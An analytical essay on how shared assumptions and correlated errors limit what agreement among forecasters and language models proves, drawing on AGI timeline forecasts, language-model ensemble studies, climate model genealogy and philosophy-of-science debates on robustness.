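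Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper said that the result might not extend to other programs and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted. For AI forecasters, the experiment suggests that doing their own analysis isn't always enough to avoid shared error. If it is hard to work out what a benchmark score implies about real work, forecasters who have never read each other's forecasts may still misjudge it in the same direction.

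### Language models

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program. Forecasters can similarly get estimates from a dozen models within minutes. How much they learn depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much error copies of the same model share when they make Fermi estimates, which are rough answers to questions such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models, and combined the answers in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. They split each answer's error, measured in orders of magnitude, into the model's average error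 on that question and the variation around that average. For the typical model, the average errors accounted for 91% of the variance. All the copies shared these errors, so averaging their answers could not remove them.

If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, a team of 30 would have had 74% to 79% less error than a single copy. The typical team had 1.7% less, or about 2% of the possible reduction. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. After two rounds of revision in teams of five, the spread of answers fell by 93%, but the average errors on the questions hardly changed.

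Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. A group of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups that each consisted of copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič examined was significantly better than a group of copies of the most accurate model. All the models were fairly small and none could reason at length before answering, so these results may not hold for the best current models.

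More capable models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, if accurate models fail mainly on those with one very plausible wrong answer.

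Shared mistakes like these can make a majority vote worse than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models evaluating about 1,000 items were all wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The effective number of independent votes was 2.2 by both the mean correlation and the eigenvalue method.

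In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The mean gives an effective number of 1.2 for the three models, slightly below Spiro's own figure of 1.3.

The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) treats this as a serious problem for studies that use resolved questions. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models on events that haven't happened yet. Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models had answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The mean correlation barely changed, at 0.78.

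| Sources | What the study correlated | Mean correlation | Largest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 models (Dudley and Eisenberg) | Errors in weekly cases | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Eight dispersion experts (Kallen and Cooke) | Whether estimates were too high or too low | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Copies of one language model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Errors in orders of magnitude | 0.91 | 1.1 |
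| Different language models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Errors in orders of magnitude | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Three language models (Spiro) | Errors in probabilities | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Nine language-model judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | Whether judgements were wrong | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The last column shows the limit the effective number would approach if one kept adding similar sources. The correlations are not strictly comparable, because the studies defined errors differently. Researchers may also be more likely to study and publish cases with high correlation, so we can't infer from these figures how correlated the errors of a typical group of AI forecasters would be.

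### Common news and common error

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if they don't share a mistaken assumption. Each error in Spiro's study is a probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters know nothing about the questions and always answer 50%, their errors will be identical and ρ will be 1, although neither could have done better. Unforeseeable news has a similar effect, because it makes everyone's errors larger in the same direction.

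Common news limits the benefit of averaging as much as common error does, but forecasters can reduce common error by correcting an assumption or finding a better source.

Comparing the models with a more accurate forecaster helps separate avoidable errors they share from errors no one could have avoided. On Spiro's questions, the average squared error was 0.084 for the Metaculus community and about 0.175 for the models. With a correlation of 0.77, two models share about 0.135 of that 0.175. As a rough correction, suppose that no one could have avoided the community's 0.084. Subtracting it from both figures leaves 0.051 shared out of 0.091, a correlation of about 0.56. News that no one could have foreseen would then explain some of the original correlation, but the models would still share much avoidable error. The community may also have seen news that the models lacked, so some of this error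 could come from missing information rather than faulty judgement.

All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This looks more like a shared bias than the effect of unforeseeable news, which one would expect to push errors both ways over hundreds of questions.

Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro found no clear effect after accounting for how both tended to move towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it doesn't rule out an influence.

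### How many outcomes are enough?

Even if the errors are well defined, a few outcomes give only a vague estimate of ρ. For n separate questions, the standard error of an estimated correlation is approximately:

(1 − ρ²) / √(n − 1)

If the correlation between two sources' errors is estimated at 0.6 from ten questions, its standard error is about 0.2. A 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so five sources could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.1 to more than 5 independent ones. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 165 questions.

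The questions also have to be reasonably separate. Polls of fifty states on the same night don't give fifty independent tests, because one surprise in turnout can affect them all. Having more sources than questions can make the eigenvalue method underestimate the effective number of sources. Suppose an analyst has ten independent sources but only five questions. After she subtracts each source's mean error, the correlation matrix has at most four eigenvalues above zero. These add up to ten, so the largest is at least 2.5, and the method gives an effective number of 4 or less instead of 10.

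A correlation measured on short-term questions may also be wrong for long-term ones. Suppose several forecasters predict effective compute using the same annual growth rate, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Each forecaster also makes a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, whatever the horizon. For forecasts one year ahead, the shared variance is 0.04 and the separate variance is 0.25, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.14. At ten years, the standard deviation of the shared error has grown to 2 orders of magnitude, and ρ is 0.94. An analyst who measured ρ after one year would conclude that the forecasters were nearly independent, and would greatly underestimate the correlation between their ten-year errors. In other cases ρ could fall with the horizon, for example if forecasters use the same data for next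 year but rely on their own judgement after that.

### What can be scored for AI forecasts now

Analysts can already score some inputs to AI forecasts, because data on spending, chips and algorithmic progress become available long before AGI. By the figures in Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, Cotra's 2020 forecast and its 2023 successor both underestimated the growth of effective compute by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, so they shared this error completely. Nobody can properly score their estimates of how much compute transformative AI requires until someone builds it.

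Short-term forecasts of AI's abilities can also be checked against outcomes. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and all three gave medians of 3 to 3.5 hours. If the answer is 12 hours, the medians will be between 1.8 and 2 doublings too low, so nearly all of the error will be shared. One outcome can reveal a large shared error, but estimating a correlation requires many outcomes.

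Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025 and Todd's comparison of predictions with 18 months of progress cover more outcomes. Both focus mainly on which forecasters were most accurate. With each person's answers, an analyst could also calculate how correlated each pair of forecasters' errors are and check whether people who rely on the same models or data cluster together.

The institute's panel answers new questions every month, so it could accumulate 165 resolved questions within a few years. But ten questions about METR's time horizon on different dates would provide little more information than one, because they all follow the same trend. Questions about chip supply, company spending and the use of AI at work would give more independent outcomes. If the same people also made five-year forecasts of each quantity now, analysts could eventually check whether errors are more correlated for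 forecasts further into the future.

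## How can shared assumptions be found before the outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but an analyst can still look for shared assumptions. She can trace inputs to their origins, map the people and code behind the sources, change a shared input at once in every forecast that uses it, run one group's figures through another group's model, and check whether forecasters revise their dates together. These checks can identify which forecasts would fail together if an assumption were wrong, but they don't measure the correlation between the forecasts' errors or prove that the assumption is wrong.

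### Tracing each input to its origin

The analyst lists every number and structural choice in each source forecast, then traces each one back until she reaches a measurement or somebody's judgment. If items from two forecasts trace back to the same measurement or judgment, those forecasts share an input.

Epoch AI's 2023 review is a good test case because it lists ten forecasts and the average weight that eight of its staff gave to each. Among the models, the staff gave half the weight to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors and the next most to the model in Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. Davidson's model treats AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts to build AGI and estimates how likely the next attempts are to succeed. The other three models extrapolate from past transformations of the economy, count the discoveries that AI still seems to need, or estimate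 when computers could simulate a whole human brain. Among the forecasts based on judgment, the staff gave the most weight to Samotsvety (2023), a team with a strong record in forecasting contests.

| Forecast | Weight within its group | Median | Known link to biological anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | |
| Biological anchors | 50% | 2052 | The model itself |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | After 2100 | Borrows some inputs |
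| Economic transformations | 16% | After 2100 | None |
| Count of discoveries | 3% | After 3000 | None |
| Brain simulation | 3% | 2064 | None |
| *Judgments* | | | |
| Samotsvety | 40% | 2043 | None stated |
| Metaculus | 23% | 2039 | Unknown |
| Cotra's 2022 update | 17% | 2040 | Derived from it |
| Karnofsky | 12% | 2060 | Lists it as an input |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 8% | 2059 | None stated |

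Two of the judgments, Cotra's update and Karnofsky's forecast, build on the first model. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky also lists a survey of AI researchers, Davidson's model and studies of economic growth among his inputs.

Davidson's model is harder to classify. It defines an "attempt" in three ways: as a calendar year, as a 1% increase in total research effort, or as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. The computation version takes its figures for computing prices and its high-end projection of spending from a draft of Cotra's report. Like Cotra, it also makes some use of Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the premise that training computation drives progress is central to both this version and biological anchors. But the three versions give central estimates of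 4%, 8% and 13% for AGI by 2036, which average about 8%, and without the computation version the average would be 6%. The result therefore depends only a little on the borrowed inputs and much more on Davidson's judgment of how often ambitious technologies have succeeded in the past.

An error in a shared source can push two forecasts in opposite directions. The image-recognition study behind Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress found that the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. A comment under Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) quotes her explanation that she started from this figure and assumed slower progress, because a transformative system would be harder to optimise than a narrow benchmark. Davidson uses the same 44-fold figure to judge how much extra computation contributes compared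 with extra research. If the study overstated progress in algorithms, Cotra's date would be too early, while Davidson's computation version would underestimate the contribution of computation and so give too low a probability of AGI by 2036.

The ten forecasts provide eight lines of evidence if Cotra's update and Karnofsky's forecast are grouped with biological anchors as one. A strict analyst might also group Samotsvety with Metaculus, leaving seven, because Samotsvety selects people partly for their results on Metaculus and adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question.

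The unequal weights reduce the number further. If sources are independent and equally accurate, the variance of their weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so the effective number of sources is 1 divided by that sum. If a reader gives Epoch AI's two groups equal weight, ten independent forecasts would have an effective number of 6.5. Treating biological anchors and its two descendants as one source reduces this to 4.2, and then merging Samotsvety with Metaculus reduces it to 3.5. These figures are rough, but about four separate lines of evidence seems a fair estimate. Karnofsky also used other sources, which would raise the number slightly, while Metaculus forecasters had probably read several of the other forecasts, which would lower it.

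The analyst can also remove a family of forecasts and recalculate. Removing Cotra and Karnofsky moves the combined judgment for 2050 only from 57% to 59%, although their entries make the judgments look better supported than they are. Removing biological anchors lowers the models' average for 2050 from 29% to 11%. (Epoch AI's own total is 27% because it used fitted curves instead of the rounded figures in its table.) Astral Codex Ten no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, so an error in one model affected most of the five models' average probability for the next few decades.

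Readers can trace shared assumptions only as far as forecasters document their sources. One anonymous member of Samotsvety gave AGI a 23% chance by 2030, 44% by 2050 and 67% by 2100, with a median of 2060. Epoch AI's table lists Karnofsky's forecast as 24%, 44% and 67% for the same years, with the same median. The published record doesn't show whether this is a coincidence or one forecast influenced the other.

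Karnofsky never published the first two of those figures. Epoch AI got them by fitting a curve to his probabilities for 2060 and 2100. He had said only that the chance by 2036 was more than 10%, so the 24% by 2030 comes largely from the curve. Epoch AI warned that such curves would miss important aspects of people's beliefs, but it fitted the same type of curve to all ten forecasts. An analyst therefore has to list the assumptions added by whoever combined the forecasts, as well as those in the sources.

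### Mapping people, organisations and code

Where forecasters haven't documented their inputs, an analyst can instead record each source's authors, reviewers, funders, citations and code, and link any two sources that have one of these in common. Closely connected sources are the most likely to share assumptions that nobody wrote down.

Climate scientists have looked for shared assumptions more thoroughly than AI forecasters have. The centres that build climate models often copy code from each other, so an average of many models can include the same code several times. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell warn in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble* that duplicated code and shared data can bias the mean and variance of a collection of models and make the sample seem larger than it is.

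In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) used clustering to group climate models by how temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in their simulations. Models from the same institution were very similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) studied the next generation of models and proposed that some were so similar because they shared code. They also suggested that centres differ in which aspects of the climate they care about and which data they judge their models against, which could make each centre's successive models alike.

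Kuma and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used published descriptions to reconstruct the code ancestry of 167 models and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties, and some families ran relatively warm or cold. Several models in the most recent collection had a much higher climate sensitivity (the warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide) than estimates based on multiple kinds of evidence. Weighting the models by family or shared code removed part of the difference between this collection and the previous one.

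It helps to know both which models produce similar output and which share code. Two models can produce similar output because both are right or because they share a mistake, and clustering alone can't show which. They can also share code that hardly affects the result. If models that share code produce more similar output than models that don't, the shared code probably matters.

AI forecasters can seldom group forecasts by their outputs, because most forecasts consist of a date and a few percentiles. Grouping them by date could also mislead. The forum post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* describes a forecast made by modifying Cotra's code and inputs. Its author later settled on a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI, about twenty years before Cotra's original date. A flaw in the structure of Cotra's model would affect both forecasts, even though their dates are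 far apart.

Organisations are easier to map. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published Cotra's and Davidson's models, which received 78% of the weight given to models in Epoch AI's review. Cotra and Karnofsky also worked there, and their forecasts received 29% of the weight given to judgments. Davidson thanks Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts for comments. Samotsvety thanks Eli Lifland, who later worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, and says that most of its members had read or skimmed a report by Carlsmith on AI risk.

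These links show how an assumption could have spread, but not that it did. Cotra and Davidson worked for the same organisation and commented on each other's subject, yet their models' median forecasts are at least 50 years apart. Karnofsky disclosed that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and noted that outside experts had reviewed its main reports. Outside review can catch an error in one report, but it doesn't add an independent forecast. Karnofsky also agreed with critics that the discussion of these questions was too small, homogeneous and insular.

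### Changing a shared input everywhere at once

An analyst can find out how much a shared input matters by changing it by the same amount in every source that uses it and recalculating the combined forecast. Variance-based sensitivity analysis does this systematically and divides the variance of the result among the inputs.

Suppose a forecaster calculates the number of years until a milestone by dividing the gap in effective compute by the yearly growth in effective compute. She thinks the gap is equally likely to be 5 or 7 orders of magnitude, and growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude a year.

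| | Growth of 0.5 | Growth of 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 5 | 10 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| Gap of 7 | 14 years | 7 years | 10.5 years |
| Average | 12 years | 6 years | 9 years |

The four possible answers have a variance of 11.5. To find how much of this comes from growth, she averages over the gap, which gives 12 years for slow growth and 6 for fast growth. These averages have a variance of 9, or 78% of the total. Averaging over growth instead gives 7.5 and 10.5 years, with a variance of 2.25, or 20%. The last 2% comes from the interaction between the inputs, since an error in the gap changes the answer by more years when growth is slow.

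These percentages are also the correlations between teams' errors when several teams copy one input and estimate the other independently. Five teams that share the growth figure are equivalent to 1.2 independent teams, while five that share the gap are equivalent to 2.8. A second source for growth would therefore be much more useful than one for the gap.

The calculation understates the uncertainty if each team runs its own simulation. The five teams would then draw separate values for growth, as if they had measured it independently, and the average of their answers would seem to have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Drawing one growth value for all five teams gives a standard deviation of 3.1 years.

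The results also depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. If every team copied a growth figure with an unrealistically narrow range, growth would seem unimportant even if the figure were badly wrong. The ranges should therefore include values that critics of the sources consider plausible. If the inputs are correlated, for example because fast growth tends to go with a small gap, she has to sample them jointly and can no longer divide the variance neatly between them. She also cannot vary an assumption that the model has no input for. In this example, varying the gap and growth cannot test whether closing the gap would be enough.

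### Putting one group's inputs through another group's model

When two groups disagree about a date, they may disagree about the inputs or about the model. An analyst can investigate by running one group's inputs through the other group's model, then comparing the result with the first group's direct answer.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. The participants had forecast spending on the largest AI training runs and progress in algorithms, both inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Hadshar put their figures into the model and left its other inputs unchanged. The participants had also estimated the chance of TAI by 2070. The survey defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

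| | Epoch AI's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Model's median for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Group's direct answer for 2070 | not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

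The superforecasters' inputs moved the median by 29 years. Their expectation of slow growth in spending contributed most, closely followed by their lower figure for algorithmic progress. But with these inputs the model still gave a 53% chance by 2070, fourteen times their direct answer, so their views on spending and algorithms explain only part of their scepticism. They may also have doubted that the model's estimate of the required computation was high enough, that any amount of computation would be enough, or that such a system would make the economy grow by 15% in a year.

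In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, this time including hardware prices. They kept her distribution for the computation required, because the tournament had no question about it. The median moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the probability by 2070 was around 35%, still far above 3.75%. The biggest cause of the change was again spending, which Cotra expected to double every 2.5 years and the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, halving the computation required every 1.6 years rather than every 2 to 3.5.

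For 2050, the superforecasters' inputs lowered the Direct Approach's probability of TAI from 70% to 38% and biological anchors' from 46% to 20%. These drops of 32 and 26 percentage points are larger than the 18-point difference between the two models when both use the superforecasters' inputs. This suggests that disagreement about inputs mattered at least as much as the choice between these two models. But both models assume that enough computation will produce TAI, so comparing them can't show how much the forecasts depend on that assumption.

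The low direct answers may not reflect a judgement about that assumption either, because they depend heavily on how the question defined the milestone. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, would exist by 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they also gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The second figure is almost exactly what Cotra's model gave for 2050 with the superforecasters' inputs, so whether they rejected the model's conclusion or roughly agreed with it depends on which direct answer one uses.

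Some of their answers were also inconsistent. Their median probability of growth above 15% was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. A group's direct answers therefore don't always reliably show what it believes.

Hadshar warns that the tournament questions didn't match the models' inputs exactly. For example, the question about algorithms covered image recognition up to 2030, using the same measure as the 44-fold figure. The models needed estimates of progress in general AI for decades after that. An analyst who plans an exchange of inputs can avoid much of this mismatch by asking for each input in the model's own terms and using one definition of the milestone throughout.

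The exercise also revealed a mistaken input early. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2024 was $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023. This low input explains part of the difference between their forecasts and the modellers'.

### Checking whether forecasters revise together

Finally, the analyst can keep a dated record of each forecaster's revisions and check whether forecasters revise in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* has such a record for 15 sources, including Cotra, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, the Metaculus community and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates for AGI earlier. During 2025, most of those who revised moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier.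 From January to April 2026, everyone who revised chose an earlier date.

If eight forecasters revised independently, and each was as likely to move earlier as later, all eight would move in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The forecasters clearly weren't revising independently, but that doesn't show that they share a bias. People who make no mistakes in common will still revise together if they learn the same news, just as two doctors may both change their diagnosis after seeing the same blood test.

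Suppose AGI will arrive in 2034. One forecaster says 2040 and another says 2030. After an impressive new system comes out, both move three years earlier, to 2037 and 2027. Their revisions are identical, but one date is still too late and the other too early, so averaging them cancels some of the error. Conversely, two forecasters can share a false assumption for years without revising at the same time, or at all.

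An analyst needs the reasons for each revision to tell whether forecasts moved together because of new evidence or because of a shared error. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 after corrections to the *AI 2027* model. Anyone else who pushed their forecast back for that reason had been relying on the same model. In contrast, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) discusses what GPT-5 suggested about the returns to larger training runs, and extrapolates time horizons that double every 170 days. GPT-5 was new evidence for every forecaster. The time horizons were new evidence too, but the AI Futures Project had also built its original model around them, so an error in METR's measurements could have moved both forecasts in the wrong direction.

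She can also ask whether the news was relevant to the forecaster's stated method. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons should revise when METR publishes a new measurement. Davidson's model has no input for benchmark results, so a forecaster who uses it but changes their date after a new benchmark score must also be relying on something else.

Forecasters sometimes revise a forecast because they have changed their method. Samotsvety's members raised their probability of AGI by 2100 from 73% to 81% within a few months. They mentioned new AI systems and Microsoft's talks about investing in OpenAI, but also said they now relied more on thinking through AI progress year by year. Epoch AI thought the move away from models based on general historical patterns was a large factor. If so, Samotsvety's new forecast was probably less independent of models such as Cotra's than the old one, even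 if it was also more accurate.

FutureSearch's record is limited as evidence because it assigns each forecast to one of four dates, which hides who revised first, and because it treats somewhat different milestones as the same. With exact dates, an analyst could check whether forecasters tend to revise soon after a new AI system comes out or soon after another forecaster publishes. If they mostly follow other forecasters, their revisions are weaker evidence that the new date is right.

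## How much does agreement between models prove?

An analyst who knows what her sources share still has to decide how much their agreement should raise her confidence. Philosophers of science discuss this question as one of robustness, meaning that a result holds when the model changes. Agreement is evidence only against explanations that would have made the models disagree, so the result could still come from an error that affected all the models in the same way.

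### The debate about robustness

Every model that a biologist can solve contains simplifications she knows to be false. When a model gives a surprising result, she can't tell whether the result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He summarized the idea as "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He compared three models of how species evolve in a changeable environment. All three implied that species evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions when the environment is uncertain, so he concluded that the result did not come from any one model's simplifications.

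Levins wanted the models to share a biological assumption. The philosopher Michael Weisberg (2006) later explained that their agreement then supports the claim that if the shared assumption holds, the result follows, whichever simplifications the biologist adds. The biologist needs separate evidence that the assumption holds.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) objected that agreement alone is weak evidence about the world. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true too. But Levins's models were all false by his own account, and it isn't obvious why false models should be right wherever they agree. They may agree only because of something they have in common.

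William Wimsatt described cases of false robustness in 1981. One concerned group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because it helps a group survive, even if it harms the individuals that carry it. Many mathematical models agreed that group selection would rarely matter. When the biologist Michael Wade reviewed them in 1978, he found that they shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection. For example, they typically assumed that migrants from all groups mix in one pool before founding new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups. Wade's own experiments with flour beetles had found a stronger effect than the models led people to expect.

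In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker described two conditions, either of which would make agreement among climate models good evidence for a prediction. Scientists could know that at least one of the models is probably right about the prediction, or they could show that the models are much more likely to agree if it is true than if it is false. Parker concluded that scientists had not generally established either condition for the models of the time. Her conclusion was only about the evidence that agreement adds, and climate scientists also have physical theory and observations to support their predictions.

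Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives a way to choose which models to add. He argues that a further agreeing result counts when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water, and one explanation was that they were alive. Seeing the same motion in particles from a hundred more plants would not have tested that explanation. Brown ruled it out by seeing the motion in powdered glass and rock. The glass only had to differ from the pollen in being lifeless. But because Brown used water both times, this comparison couldn't rule out currents in the water.

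### Agreement in numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will automate coding before 2030. Each model she consults has an 80% chance of predicting this if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. One such prediction raises her probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%.

If three models err independently, they all report the claim with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is true and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is false. Three agreeing reports therefore raise her probability to 95%.

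Now suppose there is an even chance that all three models repeat one result, perhaps because they took the decisive input from the same place. The probability of three agreeing reports is then:

- if the claim is true: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656
- if the claim is false: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.164

Her probability is now 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.164), or 80%. The table gives the result for other chances of repetition.

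| Chance that all three models repeat one result | Probability of the claim after three agreeing reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 73% |

Even a 10% chance of repetition nearly doubles the probability that she is wrong, from 5% to 9%.

More agreement of the same kind can make her less confident. Suppose there is an even chance that the models all repeat one result. Her probability is then 80% if three models agree, but 75% if ten do. Each independent model misses a true claim one time in five, so ten of them would all report it only about 11% of the time. When all ten do report a claim, the chance that they are repeating one result therefore rises from 50% to 91%.

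The forecaster's probabilities also illustrate Schupbach's advice. If the three models agree and she adds a fourth that might be repeating the same result, her probability stays at about 80%. It rises to 91% if the fourth model agrees and could not have been repeating that result.

Orzack and Sober describe a worse problem than repetition. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the models share a mistake which makes them all report the claim whether or not it is true. Three agreeing reports then raise the probability of the claim to 73%, no more than a single report from a model without this problem would. Ten agreeing reports raise it only to 59%. As more models agree, the probability falls back towards its starting value of 50%.

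Nobody can precisely measure the chance that AI forecasts share a mistake. But an analyst who is 95% confident in a forecast because three models agree is assuming that this chance is close to zero.

### Simplifying one model

Thomas Kwa tried something close to Levins's procedure in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He simplified the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. He left out time horizons, assumed that AI never fully automates AI research, and let the tasks left to humans slow down the rest. These choices mostly delay automation, but his median date for 99% automation of AI research and development was still 2032. He concluded that the original model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications".

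Kwa observed that a single parameter in the original model, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model doesn't contain that parameter and still reaches near-complete automation in the early 2030s, which counts against the explanation that early dates depend on an optimistic value for it.

The result is weaker evidence where Kwa followed earlier work. He describes his parameter values as educated guesses, drawn from other timelines models and asking around, and his projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the original model's. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He uses "wall" to mean, roughly, that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030 while developers find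 no breakthroughs or useful new ways to spend their resources. Models that assume this won't happen will agree about the date even if it does happen.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact date it predicts. He also doubts that anyone could test it on past data, because AI did very little to automate AI research before 2025.

### Three methods with similar dates

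In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that three methods of predicting automated coding gave similar dates. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first method extrapolates time horizons, the second coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work), and the third the leading AI developer's revenue. The group called the agreement "a somewhat encouraging sign" about robustness but added that it was still very uncertain.

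All three methods are ways to set one number, the effective compute that an automated coder requires, in an updated version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The same model then calculates when a developer will have that much compute.

| | Time horizon | Coding uplift | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | METR's timed software tasks | Staff surveys, a METR study and a private estimate | Developers' annualised revenue |
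| Level that corresponds to automated coding | The forecasters' judgment | Follows from current uplift and how fast it is rising | The forecasters' judgment |
| Growth of effective compute | Shared model | Shared model | Shared model |
| Who chose the parameters | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead | The same three | The same three |

The methods differ in the first two rows, which makes their agreement more informative. If METR's tasks were a poor guide to real software work, the time-horizon method would be off, but there is no reason the revenue method would be off by the same amount. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that revenue can keep rising because of wider adoption and generous financing while AI's abilities stand still. Another pointed out that competition could hold revenue down while abilities improve. Neither problem would affect the time-horizon method. The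 agreement is therefore some evidence that a quirk in METR's data did not produce the group's earlier dates.

The evidence for the second and third methods overlaps more than it appears from the table. Both draw on figures from Anthropic, whose staff reported large speed-ups and whose revenue has grown tenfold a year. Both also use versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters relate revenue to this index. They also used Anthropic's trend on the index to adjust the staff surveys, because the newest model covered by the surveys was unusually capable.

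Different parameter values would easily have made the methods disagree, as the group's simple version of the uplift method shows. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra work engineers get done thanks to AI, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the extra work doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra work then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

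| Current uplift | Doubling time of the extra part | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months (adjusted from the surveys) | 9 | Spring 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The date moves by three years depending on which evidence one trusts. The time-horizon method's date can move even more if the parameter Kwa singled out still has a similar effect. The three methods agree at the values the forecasters chose, so it matters how they chose those values.

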